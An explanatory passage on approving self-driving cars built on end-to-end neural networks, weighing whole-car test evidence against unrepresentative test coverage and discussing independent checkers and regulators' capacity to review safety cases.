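Technology-neutral rules imply that a car driven by an end-to-end network can be approved if the evidence for the whole car is good enough. Safety is a property of the car in traffic, not of the network alone. Chen and colleagues cite a paper by Pai for this point about machine learning in general. Engineers also accept other parts mainly on test results, and few people who approve a tyre could derive its grip from the chemistry of the rubber. Evidence about the whole car also covers interactions that separate tests of a detector and a planner would miss.

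The opposing view is that such a case moves the uncertainty to a place where few people will look. Suppose a car yields correctly in 30,000 test encounters with pedestrians. If real encounters are like the tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than one in 10,000. Now suppose that 1% of real encounters differ from the tests in some way that matters, and that nobody can say how the network behaves in those. In the worst case it fails in all of them, and the limit becomes

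$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.01$$

or about one failure in 100. More tests of the same kind would barely change this figure. The conclusion depends on the side claim that the tests represent the road, which may be a single box in a case with hundreds of them, supported by a review report.

Tyres differ in this respect because physics gives engineers reasons to expect that a tyre tested at two loads will behave predictably at a load in between. Engineers have no comparable theory to predict how a network will respond to an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian. A modular car partly shares this problem because its detector is also a network, but engineers can at least test its detection and braking separately in the doubtful 1%.

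The objection therefore limits what whole-system evidence can show, but it doesn't rule out opaque components. A developer could state the doubtful 1% as a defeater of the top claim and then reduce its effect. If an independent checker stopped the car in 99% of the cases where the network fails, the limit would return to about one in 10,000, provided the checker doesn't miss the same people as the network. A lower speed near pedestrians would make the remaining failures less severe. An assessor could examine and dispute each of these numbers.

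Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent evaluates them. Where authorities do review them, they may lack the means to judge a learned driving system. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the proposal that led to the UN's working group on AI, states that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The group's April 2026 draft lists black-box behaviour among the risks. Its formal document is due in June 2027, several months after Regulation 185 could take effect.
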